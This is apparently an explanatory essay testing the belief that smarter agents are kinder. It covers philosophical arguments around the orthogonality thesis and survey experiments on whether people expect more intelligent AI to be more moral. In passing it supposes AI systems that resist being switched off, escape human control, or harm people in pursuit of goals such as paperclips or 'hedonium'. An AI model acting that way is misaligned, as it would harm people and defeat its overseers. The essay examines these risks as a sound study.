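# Does greater intelligence bring kindness? The folk belief and the evidence for it

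## What the belief claims and how it can be tested

Many people expect a more intelligent person to be a more moral one, and some expect the same of machines. The idea goes back at least to Plato's *Protagoras*, where Socrates argues that virtue is a form of knowledge and that nobody does wrong knowingly. It matters in practice now because companies are building artificial intelligence (AI) systems that outdo people at more and more mental tasks. If intelligence brings kindness, the most capable systems should also be the safest. Otherwise, developers have to supply kindness separately, and failing to do so becomes more dangerous as the systems improve.

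In *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson applied the belief to both people and machines. For people, his example was the Second World War. According to Aaronson, the academics who became Nazis were mostly second-raters who resented their better colleagues, while the Allies had John von Neumann, Alan Turing, Niels Bohr and many others of their rank. He argued that the more moral side won partly because its morality attracted cleverer people. For machines, he considered a superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human ones. AI pessimists describe one that has mastered human moral philosophy but never questions an order to make as many paperclips as possible. Aaronson thought such a mind was possible but hard to produce, because education has improved people's goals as well as their means of reaching them.

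Aaronson has since become much more worried. In a September 2026 post, *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, he wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer whose warnings about AI he had long resisted, had been right about the greatest challenge facing civilization. He also mentioned his own worries about misalignment, in which an AI system pursues something other than what its developers or users intend, or than what is good for people. He did not return to the argument about the war.

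### Five claims in one

That argument runs together several beliefs that need different evidence. Which side the clever scientists joined bears on whether two traits turn up in the same people. Whether education improves anyone's goals is a matter of cause and effect, and education is in any case a different thing from intelligence. The paperclip machine raises a further question, about minds unlike any that exist now. "Smarter means kinder" can stand for at least five claims:

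1. The correlation claim: among humans, intelligence and kindness go together.
2. The causal claim: among humans, intelligence makes people kinder, by whatever route.
3. The competence claim: intelligence improves moral competence, the ability to know moral norms, foresee good and bad effects, and justify a judgement.
4. The motivation claim: intelligence strengthens moral motivation, so that people who think better come, by thinking, to care more about avoiding harm, helping and being fair.
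5. The universal claim: all of this holds for any mind, including one that a company builds.

Each of these claims can be true while the next is false. For example, a swindler who sells worthless pension plans to widowers can hear loneliness in a voice on the phone. He remembers the names of his customers' grandchildren and knows when a customer is about to have doubts, but he does not care what happens to his customers afterwards.

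The correlation claim allows exceptions, so one clever swindler does not refute it. Even if clever people are kinder on average, the reason may be that calm, prosperous families raise children who do well in tests and also learn to be generous. In that case the causal claim is false, and raising the swindler's intelligence would not make him kinder.

Or suppose the pill does make him kinder, but indirectly. He is now smart enough to get a well-paid honest job and pay off his debts, and without debts he has more patience and sympathy for other people. He is kinder because he is more intelligent, but he has learned nothing about right and wrong, so the causal claim is true here without the competence claim being true.

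In another version, the pill does improve his moral understanding. He can predict to the month when a widower's savings will run out, and he could explain to a jury why the scheme is wrong, but he uses this knowledge to pick easier victims. The competence claim holds for him, but the motivation claim doesn't.

Perhaps enough reflection would change even this man. If he loves his mother, for example, he might come to see that his customers are somebody's parents too. Thinking would then have strengthened his motivation by extending an affection he already had. A machine whose designers gave it no affection for anyone might think just as hard and have no affection to extend, which would make the motivation claim true of humans but the universal claim false. A commenter on the LessWrong essay *the orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* made a similar point in reply to Aaronson, arguing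 that knowledge helps people achieve their goals and that most humans already have some moral goals.

Only the universal claim contradicts what the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis, the idea that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (2026), the psychologists Simon Myers and Jim Everett point out that a positive correlation between intelligence and moral alignment is compatible with that thesis. Evidence that more intelligent people tend to be kinder therefore does not settle whether more intelligent machines will be.

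### Knowing what is right and caring about it

Most of the difficulty in this subject comes from inferring moral motivation from moral competence. Myers and Everett used a questionnaire to measure the two separately in their experiments on what people expect of intelligent humans and machines. Three questions about moral competence ask how far the agent knows which things people consider wrong and why, how well it can predict when its actions will have morally good or bad outcomes, and how well it can explain why an action was right or wrong. Three questions about moral motivation ask how concerned the agent is with avoiding harm, how motivated it is to help others, and how fair it is.

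The swindler would do well on the first set and badly on the second. As a real counterpart, Myers and Everett cite research on psychopathy indicating that some people with the condition are highly intelligent and understand moral norms quite well, yet feel little of the usual motivation to follow them. The fairness question is the least clear-cut of the six because its wording includes being unbiased and impartial, and a person can fail at that through muddled thinking as well as indifference.

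Bostrom (2003) applied this distinction to machines in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He wrote that a superintelligence could easily surpass humans in the quality of its moral thinking, to the extent that ethics is a matter of thinking, but that its designers would choose its original motivations.

### Intelligence, kindness and their stand-ins

Psychologists who study intelligence usually mean general intelligence, the ability common to performance on different mental tests. People who do well at vocabulary also tend to do well at number series and at rotating shapes in their heads, and an IQ-type score estimates this shared ability. The score is a ranking, not an amount like a weight in kilograms. An IQ of 115 means that a person did better than about 84% of people the same age.

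In most arguments about AI risk, "intelligence" means instrumental rationality, or skill at achieving one's goals, whatever they are. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, quotes two similar definitions. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Stuart Russell calls an entity intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to get it what it wants, given what it has perceived.

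IQ scores and skill at reaching goals overlap but are not the same. The goal in a test is fixed, to find the right answers in a limited time, while reaching goals elsewhere also takes persistence, allies, money and luck. Someone with an IQ of 140 may abandon every project, while a swindler with an average score may keep getting what he wants. IQ scores also depend on the fact that people who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others, which need not be true of machines. Bostrom noted that the chess computer Deep Blue was smart only within one narrow domain. A finding about IQ and kindness is therefore direct evidence about people but only indirect evidence about a machine that is good at reaching its goals.

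(There is a trap in the vocabulary here. Writers on AI, including the two philosophers to whom Häggström was replying, often use "general intelligence" for a machine that matches or exceeds humans in every relevant mental ability. Below, the term keeps its psychological meaning.)

Kindness is concern for the welfare of others that moves an agent to act on it. Researchers cannot observe concern directly, so they mostly record prosocial behaviour, which is action that benefits others, whatever its motive. Either can easily occur without the other. A swindler may pay his first customers their interest promptly because satisfied customers bring in their friends, and for a year or so he would score high on prosocial behaviour. It is more common for a kind person to score low, for example by giving little to charity because they have no money.

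The belief can be tested only if neither intelligence nor kindness is part of the other's definition. On the Effective Altruism Forum, aidalahlou asked why people assume that a superintelligence would be evil when being better than humans at everything "might also include things like goodness and morality". If "everything" covers motives as well as abilities, a superintelligence would be kind by definition, but this leaves open whether engineers who build a very able machine will also get a kind one.

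### How large a link is

Researchers usually measure the spread of scores in standard deviations (SDs). On most IQ scales the average is 100 and the SD is 15, so about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115.

The correlation (r) describes how closely two measures go together, on a scale from -1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation. If intelligence and kindness correlate at r = 0.1, people who are one SD above average in intelligence are, on average, 0.1 SD above average in kindness. Because r captures only linear relations, a link that exists at the low end of the intelligence scale and then levels off can produce the same r as a weak link along the whole scale.

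The standardised difference (d) between two groups is the gap between their averages divided by the SD within the groups. If one group gives away £6 on average and another £5, and the SD is £2.50, then d = 0.4. If the amounts given in each group follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, a random member of the more generous group gives more than a random member of the other about 61% of the time. For two groups of equal size, a correlation of 0.1 between group membership and the outcome corresponds to a d of about 0.2.

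Correlations are hard to picture, and one calculation makes them easier. Pick two people at random. How often is the smarter of the two also the kinder? If both traits follow a normal distribution and correlate at r, the probability is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

The formula follows from the differences between the two people in intelligence and in kindness, which also correlate at r. In SD units, the kindness difference equals r times the intelligence difference plus an independent part. If the intelligence difference is plotted against the independent part, each in SD units, every direction from the centre of the plot is equally likely. The directions in which the first person is ahead on both traits fill an angle of π/2 + arcsin(r) out of a full circle of 2π. Adding the equal angle in which the second person is ahead on both gives the formula.

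| Correlation (r) | Chance that the smarter of two people is also the kinder | Average kindness of people with an IQ of 130 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | average |
| 0.1 | 53% | 0.2 SD above average |
| 0.3 | 60% | 0.6 SD above average |
| 0.5 | 67% | 1 SD above average |

If intelligence and kindness correlated at r = 0.1, judging someone's kindness by their intelligence would be barely more accurate than guessing. A charity that writes to a million people might still find the correlation useful, but it would be little help in deciding whom to trust.

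Poor measurement makes a link look smaller than it is. A single decision in a laboratory game is a noisy measure of how generous a person generally is. Suppose the true correlation between intelligence and generosity is 0.3, and that real differences between people account for 90% of the variation in intelligence scores but only 40% of the variation in game decisions. The researcher will then see a correlation of about 0.18.

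### From a correlation to a cause

Sometimes the recorded outcome is a poor measure of kindness. A visitor to the website AskPhilosophers noted that prisoners are said to have below-average IQs and asked whether intelligence and moral behaviour go together. The philosopher Thomas Pogge (2012) replied that prison records mislead for three reasons. Much selfish and damaging conduct in politics and business is legal. Many criminals avoid prison, and clever criminals are probably better at avoiding it. Some prisoners are innocent, and people with little education are probably over-represented among them. Pogge gave no figures, so his reply leaves open whether the link exists, and he found it credible that very young children and mentally impaired adults behave morally less often than others do. Aaronson's wartime example has a similar weakness. Several of the scientists on his list had fled Nazi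 persecution because they or their families were Jewish, so the side they ended up on reveals little about how kind they were.

Even when kindness is measured well, its correlation with intelligence may come from confounding, in which a third factor influences both traits. Family background is an obvious candidate, as in the swindler's town. Researchers can adjust statistically for factors such as parents' income or schooling, but only for those they have thought of and recorded. They also can't assign intelligence at random, as they would assign pills in a drug trial.

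Researchers therefore compare siblings who grew up together, with the same parents, the same neighbourhood and a similar household income. If the higher-scoring sibling is no kinder than the lower-scoring one, while high scorers in the general population are kinder than low scorers, the family is the likely explanation. Full siblings still differ genetically, sharing on average only half of the genes that vary between people. Identical twins share nearly all of them, so comparing twins within pairs is a stricter test. In a hypothetical example, 15 extra IQ points go with 0.2 SD more kindness across the population but only 0.05 SD more within pairs of identical twins. Three quarters of the apparent effect would then be due to things that twins share.

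Twin comparisons can overstate or understate the effect of intelligence on kindness. Twins can differ in ways that affect both traits, such as a head injury or a bad set of friends, so a link between the traits within pairs doesn't prove that one causes the other. Identical twins also usually score within a few points of each other, so chance errors in the test make up a large part of the difference between them, which can make a real effect look smaller or hide it entirely.

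AI models have their own confounder. Myers and Everett accept that today's more capable models tend to agree better with human moral intuitions, but they attribute this largely to developers' work to make the models safe. The closest equivalent to a twin comparison would be to compare the same model with and without that work.

The belief can be tested by examining the philosophical argument for it and how intelligent people and capable AI models behave when they can give, cooperate, show concern or cause harm. The answer matters more if many people hold the belief, and if it and other reassuring beliefs lead them to dismiss the worry about misaligned AI without good evidence.

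## The argument that reason leads to goodness, premise by premise

The universal claim covers minds quite unlike human ones, so it needs an argument about intelligence itself. The most developed one comes from moral philosophy and has four premises:

1. There are moral truths, or requirements of reason that apply to anyone who acts.
2. Greater intelligence finds more of them.
3. Grasping them moves an agent to act on them.
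4. What they require is kindness to beings like us.

If all four premises are true, a sufficiently intelligent machine will treat people well whatever its designers wanted. Häggström uses the name "Moral Realism Tall Order" for the combined claim that moral truth exists, that any intelligent agent can learn it, and that the agent will then be compelled to obey it. Philosophers dispute every part of this claim, and doubt about each part makes the whole less probable. *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* estimates the probability that moral truths exist at about 85%. A reader who accepts that figure, and gives each of the three later premises an 80% chance assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all four together about a 44% chance of being true.

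### Whether moral truths exist and whether intelligence finds them

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks or wants. Immanuel Kant reached a similar conclusion in a different way, arguing that any being who acts for reasons is fully rational only if it acts solely on principles that it could will everyone to follow.

Alan Gewirth's *Reason and Morality* (1978) makes a related argument, applied here to the pension swindler. The swindler acts for a purpose, so he regards that purpose as good. He can't pursue any purpose without freedom and basic well-being, so he must regard those as goods he needs. He must therefore hold that he has a right to them, which means that other people ought not to take them away. His only ground for claiming this right is that he is an agent with purposes. His customers are too, so he contradicts himself if he denies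 them the same right.

Alasdair MacIntyre objected in *After Virtue* (1981) that needing something is different from having a right to it. The swindler can want his freedom badly, and hire good lawyers to keep it, without believing that anyone owes it to him. If he never claims a right, consistency doesn't require him to grant one to the widowers. Kant's modern defenders face a similar reply. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible and pursues it with perfect coherence.

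Moral sceptics doubt that there are moral truths to find. In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), J. L. Mackie argued that objective values would be unlike anything else in the universe, because merely knowing about one would give a person a motive to pursue it. Learning a physical fact, such as the mass of an electron, doesn't by itself give anyone a motive. On this view, the more strongly a moral truth would motivate anyone who learned it, the stranger it would have to be, and the less reason there is to think it exists.

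If moral truths exist, it is natural to expect a more intelligent mind to find more of them, as better mathematicians find more theorems. David Hume's best-known objection is that facts about how the world is imply nothing about how it ought to be, unless a value is already among the premises. A machine could have an exact description of what famine does to a body and still have no premise that implies famine is bad. Häggström adds that intelligence also protects against false beliefs. A more intelligent mind is less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese and, if no moral claims are true, less likely to believe those too.

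Finding moral truths might also take some faculty other than intelligence. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pains normally, except that he doesn't care about pain on any future Tuesday. So he chooses a very painful operation on Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom answers that the man could still be flawless at prediction and planning, which is what Bostrom means by "intelligence". A machine might likewise be extremely good at getting what it wants but lack whatever faculty reveals what is worth wanting.

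### From knowing to caring

Socrates argued that nobody does wrong knowingly. In the *Protagoras* he considers people who say they knew better but gave in to pleasure. He replies that if pleasure is the good, they chose less of it over more because the nearer pleasure looked bigger, as nearby objects do. Skill in measuring pleasures and pains would have corrected the mistake. This argument fits someone who drinks too much the night before an exam better than it fits a swindler. The skill is in measuring one's own pleasures and pains, so perfecting it might only make the swindler more prudent.

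Thomas Nagel tried to derive concern for others from prudence in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). People go to the dentist now to spare themselves toothache next year. Nagel argued that the later pain gives them a reason to act now because the present is only one time among others that are equally real. In the same way, he thought, each of us is only one person among others who are equally real, so other people's pain gives us reasons to act too. The standard objection, as Petersen explains, is that people are compensated later for sacrifices they make for their future selves, but not for those they make for strangers. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought the distinction between one person and another was too fundamental to ignore when deciding what it is rational to aim for.

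Russ Shafer-Landau, in *Moral Realism: A Defence* (2003), argued more modestly that a moral belief can motivate a person without help from any prior desire, but that exhaustion, depression or a strong contrary impulse can leave it without effect. That may be true of people, but an argument about all minds needs a stronger claim, because a machine's design might block the motive as depression can in a human.

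Hume denied that belief can motivate by itself. Reason, he wrote, is "the slave of the passions". New facts can still change what a person wants. A reader's comment on Oxford University Press' *What might superintelligences value?* (2015) gives the example of someone who wants a glass of gin, learns that the glass contains petrol, and stops wanting to drink it. The person wanted a pleasant drink all along, and the new fact only changed which glass would satisfy that desire. On Hume's view, a machine that wants paperclips could learn that killing people is wrong and not care.

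The plainest counterexample is a person who knows what is right and is indifferent to it. Psychologists have studied people with psychopathy as possible real cases, and have checked whether professional ethicists behave better than their colleagues. But because the premise is about every mind, a single coherent case would refute it, even a hypothetical one. Defenders can reply that such a person doesn't really know what is right. Müller and Cannon (2021) point out in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that several traditions in ethics hold that real knowledge that an act is right supplies a motive to do it. But if knowledge has to supply a motive to count as real, it is less obvious that intelligence brings such knowledge.

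### Truths that may not favour humans

Kant and Gewirth have a good answer to the worry that morality might not protect humans. Their requirements protect every rational agent, and most humans are rational agents. Other moral theories offer no such protection. If hedonistic utilitarianism is true, the right thing to do is maximise pleasure, and human brains are an inefficient way to produce it. Häggström recalls Bostrom's example of a superintelligence that therefore turns all the matter it can reach, including people, into "hedonium", the arrangement of matter that yields the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which almost the whole accessible universe becomes hedonium and the Milky Way is kept as a preserve for humans and other animals.

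The same problem applies to religious versions of the argument, according to an Oxford University Press publication. A superintelligence that truly understood the universe might discover a God or a cosmic purpose and give up its earlier aims, but humans could be irrelevant to that purpose. Müller and Cannon, who defend the idea that an advanced machine could reflect on ethics, think there are some arguments that human extinction would be the ethically best outcome.

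### Reasoning that widens concern

Peter Singer's *The Expanding Circle* (1981) starts from the concern for relatives and neighbours that evolution has given people. Members of a group have to justify their conduct to each other, and "because it suits me" persuades nobody else, so they offer reasons that others can accept. These reasons apply more widely than they intended. If my neighbour's interests count as much as mine, it is hard to explain why a stranger's should count for less, or why an animal's suffering should count for nothing. Singer compared reasoning to an escalator, because people who step onto it don't choose how far it takes them.

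Steven Pinker used the same image in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) to explain part of what he describes as a long decline in violence. He suggested that moral reasoning improved as IQ scores rose during the twentieth century, since IQ tests and moral reasoning both draw on the ability to step outside one's own viewpoint.

This argument fits human history better than it fits machines. Singer's escalator begins with creatures that already care about someone. Pinker says reason leads to goodness only if the reasoners care about their own well-being and live among others who can affect it and argue back. Consistency can also reduce concern for others. A man who mourns his dog and eats pork can remove the inconsistency by giving up pork or by deciding that the dog didn't matter. Pinker does not extend his argument to AI. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he wrote that being smart is different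 from wanting something, and that an intelligent system's goals come from outside its intelligence.

### When cooperation pays

A selfish but far-sighted agent has reasons to behave well. People who deal with each other repeatedly can reward honesty and punish cheating, and a more intelligent agent should see this sooner. Researchers have tested this prediction with repeated games. Bostrom describes an even stronger incentive for an agent that could rewrite its own goals and let others inspect them. An agent that started out selfish might make keeping its promises a final goal, and so become sincerely trustworthy, because partners would then trust it with better deals.

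All of this depends on having partners whose cooperation is useful. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagined rational creatures living among humans but so much weaker in body and mind that they could never make us feel the effects of their resentment. He thought that humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that justice would not restrain us. He added that Europeans' superiority over the native peoples of America had tempted the Europeans to abandon justice, and even humanity, in their treatment of them.

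People dealing with a superintelligence would be in the position of those weaker creatures. Chalmers (2010) argues in *The Singularity* that an AI system much more powerful than us, and with sufficiently different values, would have little incentive to obey our laws. Its own laws might protect us no better than ours protect ants. Self-interest supports good behaviour best where power is roughly equal, so it would give such a machine little reason to treat people well when they most needed its kindness.

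### What the orthogonality thesis claims

As Bostrom states the thesis, intelligence and final goals (what an agent wants for its own sake) are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". He writes that "more or less any level of intelligence" can in principle go with "more or less any final goal". The words "more or less" allow for exceptions such as a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long.

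Hume's view of motivation can support the thesis, but the thesis could be true even if he was wrong. An agent might have a desire that outweighs any motive its moral beliefs supply. High intelligence might not lead an agent to form those beliefs. Or a system might be so alien that it has nothing like a belief or a desire.

The philosopher Stuart Armstrong defends a narrower version in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013). He claims that "high-intelligence agents can exist having more or less any final goals", provided that the goals "are of feasible complexity" and "do not refer intrinsically to the agent's intelligence". He treats agents that humans could build separately, and tries to prove only that high intelligence constrains their final goals very little.

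One of his arguments starts from an imaginary oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the world. Suppose engineers connect it to an ordinary machine built to make paperclips. The machine uses the oracle to predict the result of each possible action, then takes the one that yields the most paperclips. The combined system is superintelligent, and its goal is to make paperclips. Anyone who thinks superintelligence always brings kindness must hold that nobody could build the oracle, or that it would refuse to answer or would mislead the machine. But any superintelligence must be able to predict the consequences of its own actions, so they have to explain why nobody could use that ability for other purposes.

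None of this shows that a clever and cruel machine is likely. A shuffled pack of cards can come out in perfect order, but the chance is small enough to ignore. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that writers prove the possibility and then proceed as if they had shown that hostile AI is probable. Bostrom notes that a logically possible combination of intelligence and goal isn't necessarily easy to build, least of all when the goal is one that respects humans. Armstrong says that for AI designers the thesis is mainly a warning that intelligence won't guarantee good goals.

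If a paperclip-maximising superintelligence can exist, however, intelligence alone does not guarantee that a machine is safe. The likelihood of a bad outcome then depends on how companies build and train their systems. Bostrom expected simple goals to be easier to give a machine than human-like values, but that is a separate claim about engineering, which the orthogonality thesis does not support.

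### Two attempts to break the thesis

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon accept the orthogonality thesis on one meaning of "intelligence" but deny that it shows that AI threatens human survival. They argue that a machine that escapes human control would need a broad ability like our own, including the ability to step back and ask whether it is solving the right problem. They compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out orders, with a general, who may see that it is better to lose a battle to win the war. In their view, the thesis holds only for the soldier's kind of intelligence. In their main example, a superintelligent Go-playing system works out that it can't win if someone turns it off. They ask why a system that can work that out couldn't also think that some things matter more than winning at Go.

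Häggström replies that the machine could consider another goal perfectly well and reject it, because the only standard it has for judging that goal is the one it already holds. A paperclip maximiser considering whether to protect ecosystems instead would judge each choice by how many paperclips it leads to, and would usually keep its goal. It might switch if a more powerful machine threatened to destroy every paperclip it came across, but only for the sake of the paperclips. Häggström admits that his argument is somewhat circular, since it assumes that a mind can have a stable final goal, and a moral truth that motivated everyone would rule that out. The exchange shows that reflection alone is not enough. Müller and Cannon still need moral knowledge to motivate, and they mostly leave it to their opponents to prove that it might not.

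Steve Petersen accepts most of what Bostrom says but tries to reach a more hopeful conclusion. He argues that even "make paperclips" is too vague for a programmer to specify in full, because it leaves open whether staples count, or paperclips too small to hold paper. A superintelligence with a complex goal would therefore have to learn what its goal is by looking for the most coherent overall fit between its beliefs and its aims. It would also want its future versions, copies and descendants to share its goal. Software can split and merge, so there is no sharp line between a later self and a distinct successor. The machine would therefore see itself as a successor of its designers and treat their intentions as part of its own goal. The designers are connected in turn to other people, so the machine would end up weighing everyone's goals together, and Petersen thinks this is plausibly what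 ethical reasoning is.

The backward step is the weakest. Knowing where a goal came from doesn't oblige anyone to adopt the aims of whatever produced it. Natural selection shaped humans to have descendants, and people who learn this still use contraception. The lack of a sharp line between persons also doesn't remove the difference between them, just as twilight doesn't remove the difference between day and night. Petersen concedes that the argument doesn't cover a machine whose goal is simple enough to program directly. He gives about a 30% chance that superintelligences will automatically be "superethical", and agrees with Bostrom that people should be very careful.

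### Public advocates of the belief

Mo Gawdat, a former Google executive who writes about AI and happiness, is among the best-known people to hold something close to the folk belief. He expects 12 to 15 bad years in which people use AI to magnify the harm they do, followed by a rescue. He said in an August 2025 podcast interview that "when we fully hand over to AI, that's going to be our salvation" (transcribed by The Singju Post, 2025). He sees human stupidity as the problem, and Fortune (2025) reported his view that AI should replace "evil" world leaders.

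His reasons support different conclusions. In an interview with Thought Economics, he said that the smartest being on Earth is life itself, which creates with abundance rather than scarcity. Life has also created parasites and famine, so it is a doubtful model of kindness. He makes a more cautious point in Entrepreneurs' Organization's *Mo Gawdat on AI Ethics*, which quotes him as saying that people decide according to their values "as informed by our intelligence", and that AI is learning its values from us. If so, an intelligent machine that learned from cruel people could be cruel.

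Some advocates make the claim without such qualification. *A Critique of MIRI's "The Problem"* (2025) claims that a self-improving machine necessarily arrives at "Superwisdom". The essay is a reply to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superhuman AI could kill everyone.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded that institute, used to believe that a superintelligence would be moral. *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* reconstructs his reasoning from 1997. If life has no meaning, no choice is better than any other, so that possibility can't count against building a superintelligence. If life does have a meaning, humans have failed to find it, and a superintelligence could find it for them. Either way, he concluded, people should build one. He writes that he was treating "should" as a force that would bind any mind that worked it out, and that he never examined his own position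 as strictly as his opponents' arguments. In *Could Anything Be Right?* he recalls thinking that even a completely empty mind would see that it ought to think about morality. He later objected that thinking means running some particular computation, and an empty mind has none to run. He gave up the belief slowly, and *My Naturalistic Awakening* describes how he found new justifications for the same plan each time someone challenged it.

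*The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* makes the same claim as the first half of his old argument, that if moral realism is false, nothing matters, and so it would not be bad if everyone died. But people can care about their lives, and have reason to protect them, whether or not there are moral truths.

*Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), by the computer scientist Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, makes a different reassuring claim, that intelligence does not by itself produce a drive to dominate. Humans have that drive, it argues, because they evolved as social animals that compete for rank, and a machine need not share it. This agrees with the orthogonality thesis in treating motives as separate from intelligence, so a machine with no wish to dominate people may also have no wish to help them.

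## Whether people expect a smarter machine to be more moral

In nine experiments, Myers and Everett told people in the UK how intelligent an AI system or a man was, then asked how moral they expected it or him to be. In every experiment, participants on average expected the more intelligent agent to be more moral. The effect ranged from small to large, however, and in four experiments people also expected the more intelligent AI to be more dangerous.

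Myers and Everett published the work in June 2026, but the data date from 2023, in the first year or so after ChatGPT's release, according to the archive entry (Everett, 2026, *Experimental Studies on Perceptions of AI Intelligence and Morality, 2022-2025*). The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The paper reports 3,895 of them, but the samples it lists add up to 3,913. Myers and Everett describe all nine experiments as preregistered, meaning that they recorded their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data. In their supplement they name Study 1a as an exception but also link to a registration for it.

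### Two ways of asking

In Study 1a, which used the simpler design, each of the 695 participants read about only one agent, either an AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom. Some read that experts had run many tests and rated the agent's intelligence "extremely high", others that the experts had rated it "very low". Participants were asked to suppose that the experts were entirely correct, and then answered "How moral do you think OmegaAI is?" (or Tom) on a scale from 1, "not at all", to 7, "very much". Other groups read about an agent with very high or very low morality and rated its intelligence.

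In the other design, the same people rated an agent before and after a sudden change. The 739 participants in Study 1b first rated a dull or an immoral agent. Those who had read about a dull Tom then imagined that he took a new pill and became "intelligent at a super-human level". Those who had read about a dull OmegaAI imagined a breakthrough in machine learning instead. Since only intelligence changes in the story, a rise in the morality rating suggests that participants think greater intelligence brings greater morality. But people who answer the same question before and after a dramatic event may also feel that their second answer ought to be different.

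The d values from the two designs are not quite comparable. With repeated ratings, Myers and Everett divide the average change by the spread of the individual changes rather than the spread of the ratings, so a small shift that nearly everyone makes can produce a large d.

### Clever agents and good agents

In Study 1a, participants expected an extremely intelligent OmegaAI to be more moral than an unintelligent one, but less moral than the average person. Its average morality rating was 2.55 when its intelligence was very low and 3.49 when it was extremely high (d = 0.76), still below the midpoint of the scale. Tom's ratings were 4.25 and 4.85 (d = 0.64). On a second scale, from -3 to +3 with the average person at 0, participants rated the extremely intelligent OmegaAI at -0.76 and the extremely intelligent Tom at +0.60.

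Participants also inferred intelligence from morality. They rated a very moral Tom 5.24 for intelligence and a very immoral Tom 3.81, a gap of 1.5 SD. The gap was much smaller for OmegaAI, at 5.30 against 4.69.

In Study 1b, the sudden rise in intelligence raised OmegaAI's morality rating from 2.43 to 3.54 (d = 0.78) but Tom's only from 3.99 to 4.22 (d = 0.17). Myers and Everett suggest that people link intelligence to morality more strongly in machines than in humans. That is odd if people base this link on their experience with humans, and the separate groups in Study 1a showed no such difference. The starting points may explain part of the difference. Participants assumed that an unintelligent man had roughly ordinary morals, so Tom had little deficit to make up. A very unintelligent machine may not seem capable of having morals at all, in which case making it intelligent would raise its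 rating simply by making it seem capable of having them.

### When intelligence means only reaching goals

The description of intelligence in Studies 1a and 1b covered understanding the world, which includes other people. An agent that understands people better might reasonably score higher on a vague question about morality. In the last three experiments, Myers and Everett therefore narrowed the definition to instrumental rationality, telling participants that, for the purposes of the survey, a highly intelligent AI was simply one that "can more competently, creatively and effectively achieve its goals".

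They also replaced the single question about morality with separate scores for moral competence and moral motivation, each the average of three answers. Study 2a had 353 participants in separate groups, and Study 2b had 362 who rated an agent before and after the change. In Study 3, 365 people rated how the change would affect the agent, using a slider from -50 ("drastically reduced") through 0 ("remain the same") to +50 ("drastically increased").

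| Study | Agent | Moral competence | Moral motivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | OmegaAI | 2.08 to 4.01 (d = 1.55) | 2.77 to 4.03 (d = 0.89) |
| 2a | Tom | 3.05 to 5.64 (d = 2.50) | 3.79 to 4.65 (d = 0.88) |
| 2b | OmegaAI | 2.22 to 4.73 (d = 1.52) | 2.76 to 4.51 (d = 1.07) |
| 2b | Tom | 3.22 to 5.63 (d = 1.54) | 3.94 to 4.78 (d = 0.56) |
| 3 | OmegaAI | +19 (d = 1.25) | +14 (d = 0.92) |
| 3 | Tom | +19 (d = 1.23) | +12 (d = 0.89) |

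The expected rise in moral competence is easy to defend, because an agent that pursues its goals well has to predict the effects of its actions. The expected rise in moral motivation is harder to defend, since the new definition deliberately leaves the goals open and would fit a highly effective paperclip maximiser. Participants still expected the more effective agent to be more concerned about harm and more eager to help. After the breakthrough in Study 2b, they even rated OmegaAI's moral motivation slightly above the average person's.

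Study 3 is the most direct evidence that people hold the causal claim, because participants were asked what the rise in intelligence would do. They expected a modest effect. On the same slider, they put the rise in OmegaAI's intelligence at 43 points, three times the rise in its moral motivation. They expected about as much moral improvement from Tom as from OmegaAI, so the difference between man and machine in Study 2b did not recur. Dividing the changes in Study 2b by the spread of the ratings, as in Study 2a, gives about 1.3 SD for OmegaAI and 0.9 for Tom, a smaller difference than the two values of d suggest.

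Because the fairness question is ambiguous, part of the rise in motivation might reflect competence instead. This can't plausibly explain the whole effect for the AI. The average of the three answers rose by 1.75 points in Study 2b. If the other two answers hadn't changed, the fairness answer would have had to rise by more than five points on a seven-point scale.

### More trustworthy and more dangerous

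Myers and Everett also asked how trustworthy and how dangerous the agent would be. The next table gives the effect of higher intelligence on ratings of the AI in all nine experiments, including four pilot studies that had no human agent. Effects are values of d, and a minus sign means the more intelligent AI got the lower rating. For Studies 2a, 2b and 3, the morality column shows moral motivation.

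| Study | What participants read about the AI | Morality | Trust | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot A | Experts say AI will never match humans, or will soon surpass them | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Pilot B | OmegaAI fails at designing a vaccine, or succeeds | 0.63 | 1.13 | -0.22 |
| Pilot C | A system like ChatGPT becomes superintelligent | 0.22 | -0.16 | 0.80 |
| Pilot D | A basic autonomous system becomes superintelligent | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.68 |
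| 1a | Very low or extremely high intelligence | 0.76 | 1.16 | 0.00 |
| 1b | Very low intelligence, then a sudden rise | 0.78 | 1.02 | 0.01 |
| 2a | As 1a, with intelligence as skill at reaching goals | 0.89 | 1.32 | -0.08 |
| 2b | As 1b, with intelligence as skill at reaching goals | 1.07 | 1.05 | -0.17 |
| 3 | As 2b, with direct questions about the change | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.46 |

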